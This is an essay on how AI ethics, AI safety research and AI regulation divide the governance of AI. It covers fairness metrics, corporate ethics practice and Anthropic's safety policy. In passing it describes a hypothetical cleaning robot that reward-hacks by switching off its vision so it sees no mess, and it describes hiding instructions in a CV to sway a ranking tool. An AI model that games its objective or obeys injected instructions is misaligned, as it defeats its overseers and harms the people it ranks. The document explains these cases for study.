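# AI ethics, AI safety and AI regulation: how they divide the work of governing AI and how well they are coordinated

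## What AI ethics, AI safety and AI regulation each do

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, technical practices and informal norms through which people try to steer artificial intelligence. Three kinds of work make up much of it. In AI ethics, researchers and practitioners address which values AI systems should serve, whom they harm and who must answer for the harm. Their main themes are fairness, accountability and transparency. AI safety researchers look for ways AI systems can fail, serve a malicious user or escape human control, and build tests and safeguards. AI regulation consists of the binding rules that public authorities make for AI, and the standards and enforcement that give those rules effect.

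Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants. An ethicist would ask whether the ranking treats women and men alike by some defensible measure, and where a rejected applicant can complain. A safety researcher would test the software on applications unlike any it learned from, or hide instructions in a CV to see whether the ranking changes. A regulator would check whether the law permits such a product, what the supplier had to document, and who is liable if the supplier failed to document it. These questions overlap, and critics often say that the people who ask them work too separately.

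### Where each came from

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal beginnings of both AI ethics and AI safety to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems into everyday use. AI ethics gained momentum from harms that researchers documented. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 work on face analysis, which found unequal error rates across groups, and a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients. Two conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES), provided venues for such research.

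Organisations also began publishing written principles. Participants in a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, proposed that algorithms with social impact should meet standards of responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness (Gasser and Almeida 2017, *A Layered Model for AI Governance*). By 2019, the engineers' association IEEE, the European initiative AI4People, a European Commission expert group and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had all issued lists. Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues (2022), in *Governing AI*, see near-global agreement on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility, and privacy. They also observe that most big developers and users of AI had made only vague commitments to any of these principles, and that start-ups were even less likely to build them in because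 they were focused on survival.

AI safety has older roots in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) on existential risk, the possibility that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human history or take control of humanity's future. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), mainly at Google and OpenAI, turned this worry into problems a laboratory could study. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and argued that these could be discussed without invoking superintelligence.

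"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example. In the first group, the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. The robot might then knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). In the second, the designer has a sound way of judging the robot's conduct, but it takes too many resources to use often, so the robot must guess whether a stray phone is rubbish (scalable oversight). In the third, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration) or apply office habits on a factory floor (distributional shift).

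These problems have no obvious fix. A designer can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list, and a robot penalized for every change from the starting state will also resist changes that other people make. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and others, strongly supports work on privacy, fairness and policy but leaves it out as a different class of problem. The division between AI ethics and AI safety research therefore came partly from a decision about the scope of one influential paper.

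AI regulation was the last of the three to get its own name, but earlier laws already covered some uses of AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gave people a limited right to an explanation of automated decisions. Büthe and colleagues cite an OECD count of 1,459 AI-related policy measures among its members by 2021, ranging from research funding to binding law. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, a guide to auditing under the EU's AI Act when it was still a proposal, distinguishes hard governance, which creates legally binding obligations, from soft governance, which includes voluntary guidelines. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, moved a large part of AI governance in the EU from soft to hard. Its requirements range from outright bans on the riskiest uses to no added duties for most uses.

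Business resisted this move less than one might expect. Graeme Auld and colleagues, whose study Büthe's group introduces, observed companies and campaigners shift from opposing government rules to contributing proposals for them. Regulation can help firms because governments are better able than any trade body to hold all competitors to the same terms, and a firm that knows what the law permits can develop its product with less uncertainty.

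| | AI ethics | AI safety research | AI regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central question | Which values should the system serve, whom does it harm, and who answers for that? | How can the system fail, help a malicious user or slip out of human control? | What must developers, sellers and users of the system do, and what may they not do? |
| What it examines | Outputs and their effects on groups of people; products in use; the institutions around them | Mostly the model itself: test scores, inner workings, behaviour under attack | The product's purpose and risk class; the firm's documents and conduct |
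| What it produces | Principles; audits; fairness metrics (formulas that compare a system's results or errors across groups) | Safeguards; evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do); developers' published safety plans | Statutes, technical standards, orders, fines |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody directly; employers, professional bodies and public pressure can insist | The developer, over its own models | Public authorities and courts |
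| How its failure shows | Everyone has signed the principle, and a group still bears the harm with nowhere to complain | The system does in use what no test caught | No authority has the power to act on a harm, or one acts too late |

The two research fields differ in degree in what they examine. Silva sorted 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 with the help of a language model and found that 94% of the safety papers and 69% of the ethics papers relied on automated metrics. Only about 1% of the safety papers and 10% of the ethics papers included studies with human participants. The sorting used only titles and abstracts, so it shows what researchers emphasize rather than everything they did.

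### The picture of layers

People who write about AI governance often draw it as a stack of layers, an idea that comes from computer networking. In the late 1970s, engineers developed the Open Systems Interconnection model, which divides communication between computers into layers, each with its own task. The internet pioneer David Clark later described cyberspace in four layers, from physical equipment up to people. Layered models are attractive because they are modular. If designers can tell which tasks depend heavily on one another and which do not, they have far fewer connections to consider at once.

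Gasser and Almeida applied the idea to AI in 2017 with a three-layer model, which they presented only as a heuristic. The bottom layer is technical and consists of algorithms and data. The middle layer is ethical, and the top layer is social and legal, where institutions are created and responsibility is allocated. In their example, an insurer's software charges some customers more because of their sex or age. The data and code belong to the bottom layer, the breach of equal treatment to the middle one, and the question of who may forbid it to the top. Gasser and Almeida expected standards and principles in the near term and legislation for mature applications later, which is roughly the order Europe followed.

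*Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018) describes three overlapping areas: digital ethics (the moral evaluation of data, algorithms and practices), digital regulation (the relevant law) and digital governance (the policies, procedures and standards organisations use to run things). Regulation constrains governance through compliance, and ethics influences both through judgements about what is acceptable or preferable. Floridi divides ethics into hard and soft. Hard ethics helps to make or change the law and may require breaking it, as Rosa Parks did when she kept her seat on the bus. Soft ethics concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law. Floridi calls compliance "necessary but insufficient", just as a legal move in a game is not always a good one. He considers soft ethics a fair starting point only where the law already respects human rights.

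The most procedural version is Agarwal and Nene's *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Its layers run from laws at the top through standards, standardised assessment procedures, and assessment tools and metrics to certification, and each has an owner, from governments down to developers and auditors. For example, a law requires that AI systems be fair, a standard defines fairness for a given kind of system, a procedure sets out how to check it, a tool performs the check, and a certificate records the result. Ethics enters as the content of the legal requirement and has no layer of its own. Agarwal and Nene also criticise earlier layered models for rarely spelling out how to coordinate the layers.

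The omission reflects a difference between AI governance and computer networks. An engineer can replace one layer of a network without changing the others because a fixed interface defines how each layer connects to the next. Nobody has defined such an interface between ethics, safety research and law, and their subjects overlap. Fairness, for example, appears in both the technical and ethical layers of Gasser and Almeida's model.

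### Where the boundaries blur

Real failures also involve more than one of these fields. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matches three problems from the 2016 list with real incidents. In one of them, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, which looks like unsafe exploration because the system was still learning on a public road. But investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could have reviewed how the car's operators behaved and "rarely did so", and they named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. Whether anyone may expose pedestrians to a car that its makers expect to fail is an ethical question, and it took a public body to establish what went wrong.

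In their medical case, a legal protection limited the data that safe advice depended on. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an advisory tool built on IBM's Watson. Health privacy law prevented the tool from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and published studies. When a new drug was approved on results from 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for treating lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change the tool's advice.

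Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find three competing meanings of "AI safety". The widest covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including research on bias and privacy. The second concerns catastrophes, mostly from future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, defined by methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the term should have the widest meaning, because labels influence which experts governments listen to when making policy. They concede that some of AI ethics would still fall outside it, since questions of power and legitimacy, or of justice for people already harmed, are not naturally questions about reducing harm. Most institutions that use the term, however, have settled on a different meaning.

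Even official uses of the term "AI safety" differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, covers a broad range of risks from general-purpose AI, including malicious use. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to avoiding unintended harm and treats it as a property of a system in non-adversarial settings. Silva counted only work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk as safety research. Even under that narrow definition, safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, with 6.4% of accepted papers compared with 6.0%.

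Product law gives "safe" another meaning, one with legal force. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), which covers consumer goods in general, a safe product is one that in normal or reasonably foreseeable use presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, "considered acceptable and consistent with" a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. Risk combines the probability that a hazard causes harm with the severity of the harm. The definition sets a threshold, so a product is not dangerous merely because its maker could have made it safer. Safety researchers have no comparable threshold, and many of them care most about events that are improbable, enormous and remote from the buyer. A lawyer and a researcher who agree that AI must be "safe" may therefore mean very different things. The applicant-ranking software at the start of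 this section fits neither meaning well. It injures no consumer and threatens no catastrophe, but if it marks down women, it does a harm that ethicists recognise at once.

### The complaint, and what coordination would mean

Critics of the separation between these fields include Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University. In *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately*, which the university published in July 2026, he calls this separation a main reason why many AI policies fail. When a self-driving car crashes, a hiring algorithm discriminates or an AI misses a cancer, lawyers discuss liability, technologists discuss design and ethicists discuss morals. Marwala argues that these discussions produce no solutions because the groups seldom talk to one another. He proposes that legislators settle which trade-offs a law is meant to address before they draft it, and that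 engineers know which legal rights their governance frameworks must uphold before they build them.

His three layers are law, governance, and balance, which means managing tensions such as speed against safety or transparency against security. These don't quite match the three kinds of work described above. Safety research has no layer of its own and falls mostly under governance, as does much of ethics, while all three groups have to do the balancing. He argues from examples in the essay. He doesn't measure how separate the conversations are or identify a policy that demonstrably failed because they were separate, so he states the claim well but doesn't establish it. Büthe's group had made a more modest version of the claim in 2022, arguing that scholars and officials should consider ethics and governance together because the law had not yet caught up with many uses of AI.

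Testing the claim requires a definition of coordination, and the literature has no agreed one. The working definition here has four parts. First, the fields share terms, so that "safe" or "fair" means the same to the person who tests a system and the person who judges it in law. Second, they exchange evidence, so that a test result or a documented harm reaches those who could act on it. Third, every risk has a named party responsible for it, which is Marwala's own demand that the public be able to tell who answers when AI causes harm. Fourth, there is some way to settle conflicts between safeguards, such as the conflict between privacy law and clinical usefulness at the Houston hospital.

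None of the four requires the fields to merge. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of co-authorship links join researchers from the same side of the divide between safety and ethics. This figure bears only indirectly on the exchange of evidence, because an auditor or a legislator can use a result from either side without co-authoring a paper.

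## How AI ethics turns values into requirements

Before anyone can test a system for fairness, someone has to decide what fairness means for that system. In AI ethics, getting from a principle to a decision about a product takes roughly four steps. First, an organisation states a principle, for example that its systems treat people fairly. Its staff then interpret the principle for a particular use. For software that ranks job applicants, they might take it to mean that qualified women and qualified men should have the same chance of an interview. Next, they turn the interpretation into something they can check, such as a fairness metric, an impact assessment (a structured account of whom the system could harm and how, which developers normally write before launch) or an audit (an examination of the system against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders). Finally, a manager uses the result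 to decide whether to release the product, change it, limit its uses or drop it.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that these steps can't each be deduced from the one before. Getting from a principle to a rule requires facts about the technology, the setting and local customs, as well as a new value judgement every time. Each step therefore needs its own justification, and wide agreement on the principles lends little support to the final requirement.

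### How far the principles agree

Ethical guidelines for AI agree on broad principles, but less than they appear to. The five principles that Büthe's group listed match the five most common in an earlier count. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of them from after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and solidarity appeared in only six. Private companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for more than a third, while no African or South American country had produced its own.

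Documents often used the same word for different requirements. Nearly all called for transparency, but they differed on what developers should disclose, such as source code, how they used data, a system's limitations or who was responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits as a remedy, while technical solutions came mostly from companies.

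Governments have since made the principles more official. In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, unanimously approved a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It sets out values, principles and policy actions for the whole life of an AI system. Implementation is voluntary, according to the OECD's 2026 catalogue entry, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

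Much of its current use is through the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), a questionnaire-like tool that UNESCO published for governments. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, UNESCO has worked with nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, so the regions missing from the 2019 count are now among the main users. The UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out in November. India launched its assessment at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the civil-society project CADE. Ghana expects its assessment to inform a national AI strategy. These assessments examine whether a country is able to govern AI, so a supplier in Accra or Dhaka cannot learn from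 them what error rate an applicant-ranking tool may have.

### Why a principle does not settle the requirement

Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably hold conflicting versions of them. The conflict becomes apparent only when a developer has to build something. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) gives the example of sustainability, which few people oppose, yet free-trade advocates and the oil and gas industry can both claim to promote.

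With fairness, making the concept precise doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the ranking tool sorts applicants into those it advances to an interview and those it rejects, and suppose the employer can find out afterwards who was qualified. Four quantities then describe how the tool treats any group of applicants:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group that is qualified.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified.
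- FNR, the false-negative rate or miss rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool advances.

Each of the last three yields a fairness metric when an auditor compares it across groups. Equal precision has the name "predictive parity", and equal rates of both kinds of error have the name "error rate balance". A further metric, statistical parity, ignores qualifications and asks whether the tool advances the same share of each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses an identity that ties the four quantities together:

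FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

It follows from counting, regardless of how the tool works. In a group of *N* people, *Np* are qualified, and the tool advances a fraction 1−FNR of them. For each qualified person who advances, (1−PPV)/PPV unqualified people also advance, which is one for every four at a precision (PPV) of 0.8. Dividing the number of unqualified people who advance by the total number of unqualified people, *N*(1−p), gives the false-positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

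Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, with 500 qualified in group A and 200 in group B. The tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified, advanced | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, advanced | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 760 |
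| Precision | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| Miss rate | 100/500 = 0.2 | 40/200 = 0.2 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Share of all applicants advanced | 50% | 20% |

The identity gives the same rates: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B, although the tool is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of qualified applicants in each.

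If precision stays at 0.8, the employer cannot close that gap by raising group B's rate to 20%. Even if the tool advanced all 200 qualified people in group B, it could advance only 50 unqualified ones, a rate of 6.25%. The employer could lower group A's rate to 5%, but the tool could then advance only 25 unqualified people from group A and therefore only 100 qualified ones, so it would reject 400 of the 500 qualified people in that group. Except in extreme cases, such as a tool that never advances an unqualified person, unequal base rates make it impossible to equalise all three quantities.

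So somebody must choose, and the choice is a value judgement. An employer short of interviewers will care about precision, while a qualified applicant will care about the miss rate. Anyone who thinks group B has fewer qualified members because its schools were worse may prefer statistical parity, which Chouldechova considers well suited to hiring and admissions. The tool fails badly under that standard, with selection rates of 50% and 20%. The base rates also involve a value judgement, because the numbers 500 and 200 depend on how the employer defines "qualified".

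Chouldechova was writing about a real dispute of this kind. Journalists at ProPublica had studied COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. They found that, among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were right. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. A large gap remained even at the higher cut-off preferred by critics, who objected that ProPublica had set the one for "high risk" too low.

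How much such a gap matters depends on what the court does with the score. Suppose the court gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average extra penalty for black defendants then equals the gap in false-positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If the court instead uses the score to offer help, being wrongly rated high-risk brings a benefit, just as the unqualified applicant benefits from getting an interview. This is why Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

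People in companies often make this choice without realising it. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. When one recommended fairness software to engineers, they asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no answer in law or research. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found repeated reports of people who did not understand how the common metrics differ. Some ran every metric in a toolkit, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Others deleted the column recording a person's sex and assumed this dealt with the bias.

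### From a measurement to a decision

Companies have become more systematic about checking their products. In the pre-2023 studies that Deng and colleagues cover, developers found bias by chance or started fairness checks after casual conversations at work, and one organisation told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Later studies describe dedicated jobs, in-house testing routines and databases of user-reported failures. Some employees' performance targets now include documentation. Impact assessments have also become more practical. For example, Bogucka and colleagues designed a template with developers and compliance specialists, who praised it for fitting both the EU's AI Act and how they already worked.

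Most of these tools test a finished model's outputs. They help much less with earlier decisions, such as which problem to solve and which data to collect, and some ethical objections concern those decisions. Several of Ali's interviewees recalled a case in which the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature. But teams often consulted them after training the model and shortly before launch, when a recommendation to drop AI was least welcome.

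Ethics staff also lacked the authority to act on what they found. Product managers controlled the time and money, and executives set launch dates with investors in mind. At one company whose business depended on user engagement, an intern had to prove that the platform would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its users down, and he never saw evidence strong enough to do so. Another interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered teams help with making "a better product". A director outside the ethics team said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because fairness problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

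Formal audits face the same obstacle. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock and others in which 80% of auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. The figure includes any auditor who had experienced this at least once, so it does not show what share of recommendations organisations ignore. It does suggest that organisations can easily set aside an audit when they have no duty to respond to it.

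Ethics staff and engineers tend to regard product managers as the people who decide, but product managers describe their position differently. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them about generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product roles. Some of the managers, particularly in large companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the matter. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this", one of them said. In the survey, 77% named uncertainty about what "responsibility" looks like as a challenge. One of the four parts of coordination set out earlier, a named party responsible for each risk, is missing here even within a single firm.

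### Whether ethics changes conduct

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) is the cleanest test of a written code. It recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others were told that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and saw a short version of it. All of them then answered 11 dilemmas, many adapted from posts on a programmers' forum, by choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. The two groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas.

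Critics of AI ethics often cite this result, but the sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, and the answers record what people said they would do. The comparison group had also just heard that their employer took ethics seriously, so the experiment tested only whether the text of the code adds anything to a general appeal. In other professions, several similar experiments found that people with a code in front of them made fewer unethical decisions, while others found no effect.

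A possibly more useful side result came from a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cheated on them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. The experimenters didn't control who knew about the scandal, so the students who did may have differed in other ways too. McNamara and colleagues nevertheless suggest that developers may learn more from a notorious case than from a code of ethics.

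Newer research looks at whole organisations. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, respondents whose employers had principles for responsible AI were more likely to report each of the eight listed practices. After adjustment for industry and company size, their odds were 1.83 times as high for protecting data privacy and 7.06 times as high for taking ethics training. The pattern was similar for commitment from leaders. These are correlations in self-reported data, and a company that cares about ethics will probably both write principles and train its staff. Overall levels were modest: 47% of respondents reported protecting data privacy, 30% testing for bias, 25% auditing their generative AI tools and 14% adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

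In one study in Deng's review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Yet more than 120 of the review's 161 studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Only two of the 161 were controlled experiments, while 106 relied on interviews, so the literature provides much better evidence of what practitioners think has changed than of whether fewer people were harmed.

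Companies have also been uneven in keeping their public promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept commitments first made in 2023, and found clear differences between the seven original signatories and those that joined later. Nor do AI projects consistently involve people trained in ethics or law. In a survey reported in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), around 30% of respondents never worked with such experts on AI projects and only about 4% always did.

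The most recent evidence comes from the instructions that programmers write for AI coding agents, which now do much of the programming. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) examined 40,079 instruction files from 8,893 software projects and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Most of these statements concerned accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. These shares are strikingly high for working documents that no one writes for show. But the instructions mainly concern developers, maintainers and others who work on the software, while public frameworks use the same ethical vocabulary with the aim of protecting users and society.

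### The case against principles, and the replies

Mittelstadt's scepticism rests on a comparison with medicine, whose ethical principles closely resemble those in AI guidelines. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a legal duty of loyalty, whereas a company's developers answer to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, and bodies that can discipline bad doctors. AI development had none of these in 2019. The comparison is persuasive about what was missing, but medicine's history also suggests how the gaps might close. Its principles, too, lacked much force until scandals and legislation strengthened them. The Nuremberg Code followed the crimes of Nazi doctors, and in the United States the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study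 and other abuses.

Munn goes further and calls AI principles useless. He considers them meaningless, because a company can define "justice" to suit a product it has already designed; isolated, because the industry and its engineering courses neglect ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. He notes that Google announced an outside council in 2019 to review its AI work but gave it no power to stop a project. His deeper worry is that ethics takes money and attention away from better remedies and helps companies delay regulation. Critics call this "ethics washing", the use of ethics to improve a company's reputation without changing what it does. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, relays a similar warning that a published ethics statement can substitute for real accountability.

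The charge of ethics washing fits some companies better than others. Smith and colleagues distinguish ethics washing from genuine ethics work by whether a principle becomes regular practice, which researchers can check company by company. Ali and colleagues saw plenty of obstruction but still consider "ethics washing" too simple a description, because determined individuals did get products changed, though inconsistently and sometimes at a risk to their careers. The broader claim that guidelines have changed little also needs more recent evidence than it usually gets. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), for example, stated that there was little evidence that guidelines had improved the design of AI systems, but it cited a 2019 paper by Mittelstadt that is older than nearly all the research described here.

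Moreover, Munn criticizes written principles, which are only the first of the four steps. The alternatives he recommends include work on accuracy and auditing, and much of that work is also AI ethics. The ProPublica investigation shows what such work can do without any rule behind it. Outsiders used public records to identify a group that bore more of a tool's errors, and the argument that followed gave researchers and courts precise terms for different kinds of unfairness. A regulator could hardly have written a rule about unequal false-positive rates before someone had thought to measure them.

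Ethics can also supply the reasons and terms for later law, as the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines did for parts of the AI Act. Mittelstadt accepts that one could call the principled approach a success if a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users emerged from AI ethics. It is harder to say whether the years spent on guidelines brought such laws closer or delayed them. Munn can point to companies with a motive for delay, but no one has shown how soon legislators would have acted without the guidelines.

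Law also influences ethics. In the four surveys in Deng's review that asked practitioners to rank ethical concerns, privacy consistently came first, and practitioners already face binding privacy rules such as the EU's data protection law. Staff who want a budget for ethics work often get it by citing a regulation, even one that has yet to take effect. But a law doesn't always ensure that the work gets done. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where anti-discrimination law has long applied, found organisations that listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

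## How AI safety research turns hazards into tests and limits

AI safety researchers also have to turn a general worry into something a developer can check, but they usually start from a feared event instead of a value. They write a threat model, which describes how an AI system could help cause the event. They then test the system for the ability or tendency that the threat model depends on, and compare the result with a threshold the developer set in advance. If the system has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Someone then has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A full argument, with its evidence, is called a safety case, which engineers in fields such as nuclear power used long before AI developers did. More often, the argument appears in a system card, where a developer reports its tests of a new model.

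Developers call their published plans for these steps "frontier safety frameworks", where "frontier" means the most capable current models. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such risk management is voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

### One hazard, from threat model to release

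Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023 and has revised it many times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July 2026, covers only catastrophic risks. It groups biological and chemical weapons together and sets two thresholds for them, one for existing weapons and one for new kinds.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
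|---|---|---|
| Whom the model would help | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What help counts | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Doing the work of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
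| Anthropic's own plan | Keep its current protections or improve on them | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require much tighter security |

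Each threshold is a short threat model, with an attacker, an obstacle that now stops the attacker, and an outcome. The threshold for novel weapons also has a fixed baseline, because it concerns a team that would have to recruit the specialist if it had, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each new model with last year's and conclude every time that it added little.

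Testers cannot ask a student to build a weapon, so they test for this ability with substitutes, such as expert questions, planning exercises, or trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI had outside teams assess how feasible the model's plans for laboratory work were. No substitute measures the ability fully. A model may answer the questions well but still fail to get a novice through the manual work, or it may do badly because the tester used it poorly.

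Anthropic's earlier rules for this step were more exact: they set aside 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's best performance and required a sixfold safety margin below the threshold. Anthropic replaced both with more general requirements in 2024, arguing that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. The current policy sets the threshold in advance, but only in words, and doesn't name the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed it. A reader who had all the scores therefore still couldn't work out whether a model had crossed the threshold.

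Developers have sometimes responded to this uncertainty with caution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Anthropic's protections against the use of its models for known weapons begin with classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Vetted users, such as scientists with a legitimate need, can get exemptions. Staff and outside testers attack the system to find weaknesses, and the company pays bounties for those they report. Other measures guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

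Anthropic presents its argument about the remaining risk in a Risk Report, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months in addition to the system cards for new models. The report must cover the threat models, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already pose.

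### From fixed rules to arguments

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy is looser than the version it replaced. Under the 2025 version, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were well short of the policy's thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and confirmed they were sufficient. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself.

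The table shows how this applies to novel weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models well enough that even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to misuse or steal one. It thinks this would probably require security at about level four on a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones.

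Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for abilities nobody had seen yet. Both points are reasonable, but every company in the race could make the first, and if all of them rely on it, none of their safeguards is binding. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

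Anthropic has tried to limit the damage with conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will match them or wait until it can. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether these promises apply. Whether the new policy is a retreat or just a more honest description of the old one depends largely on whether Anthropic would have stopped under the earlier wording while its competitors continued, which nobody has tested.

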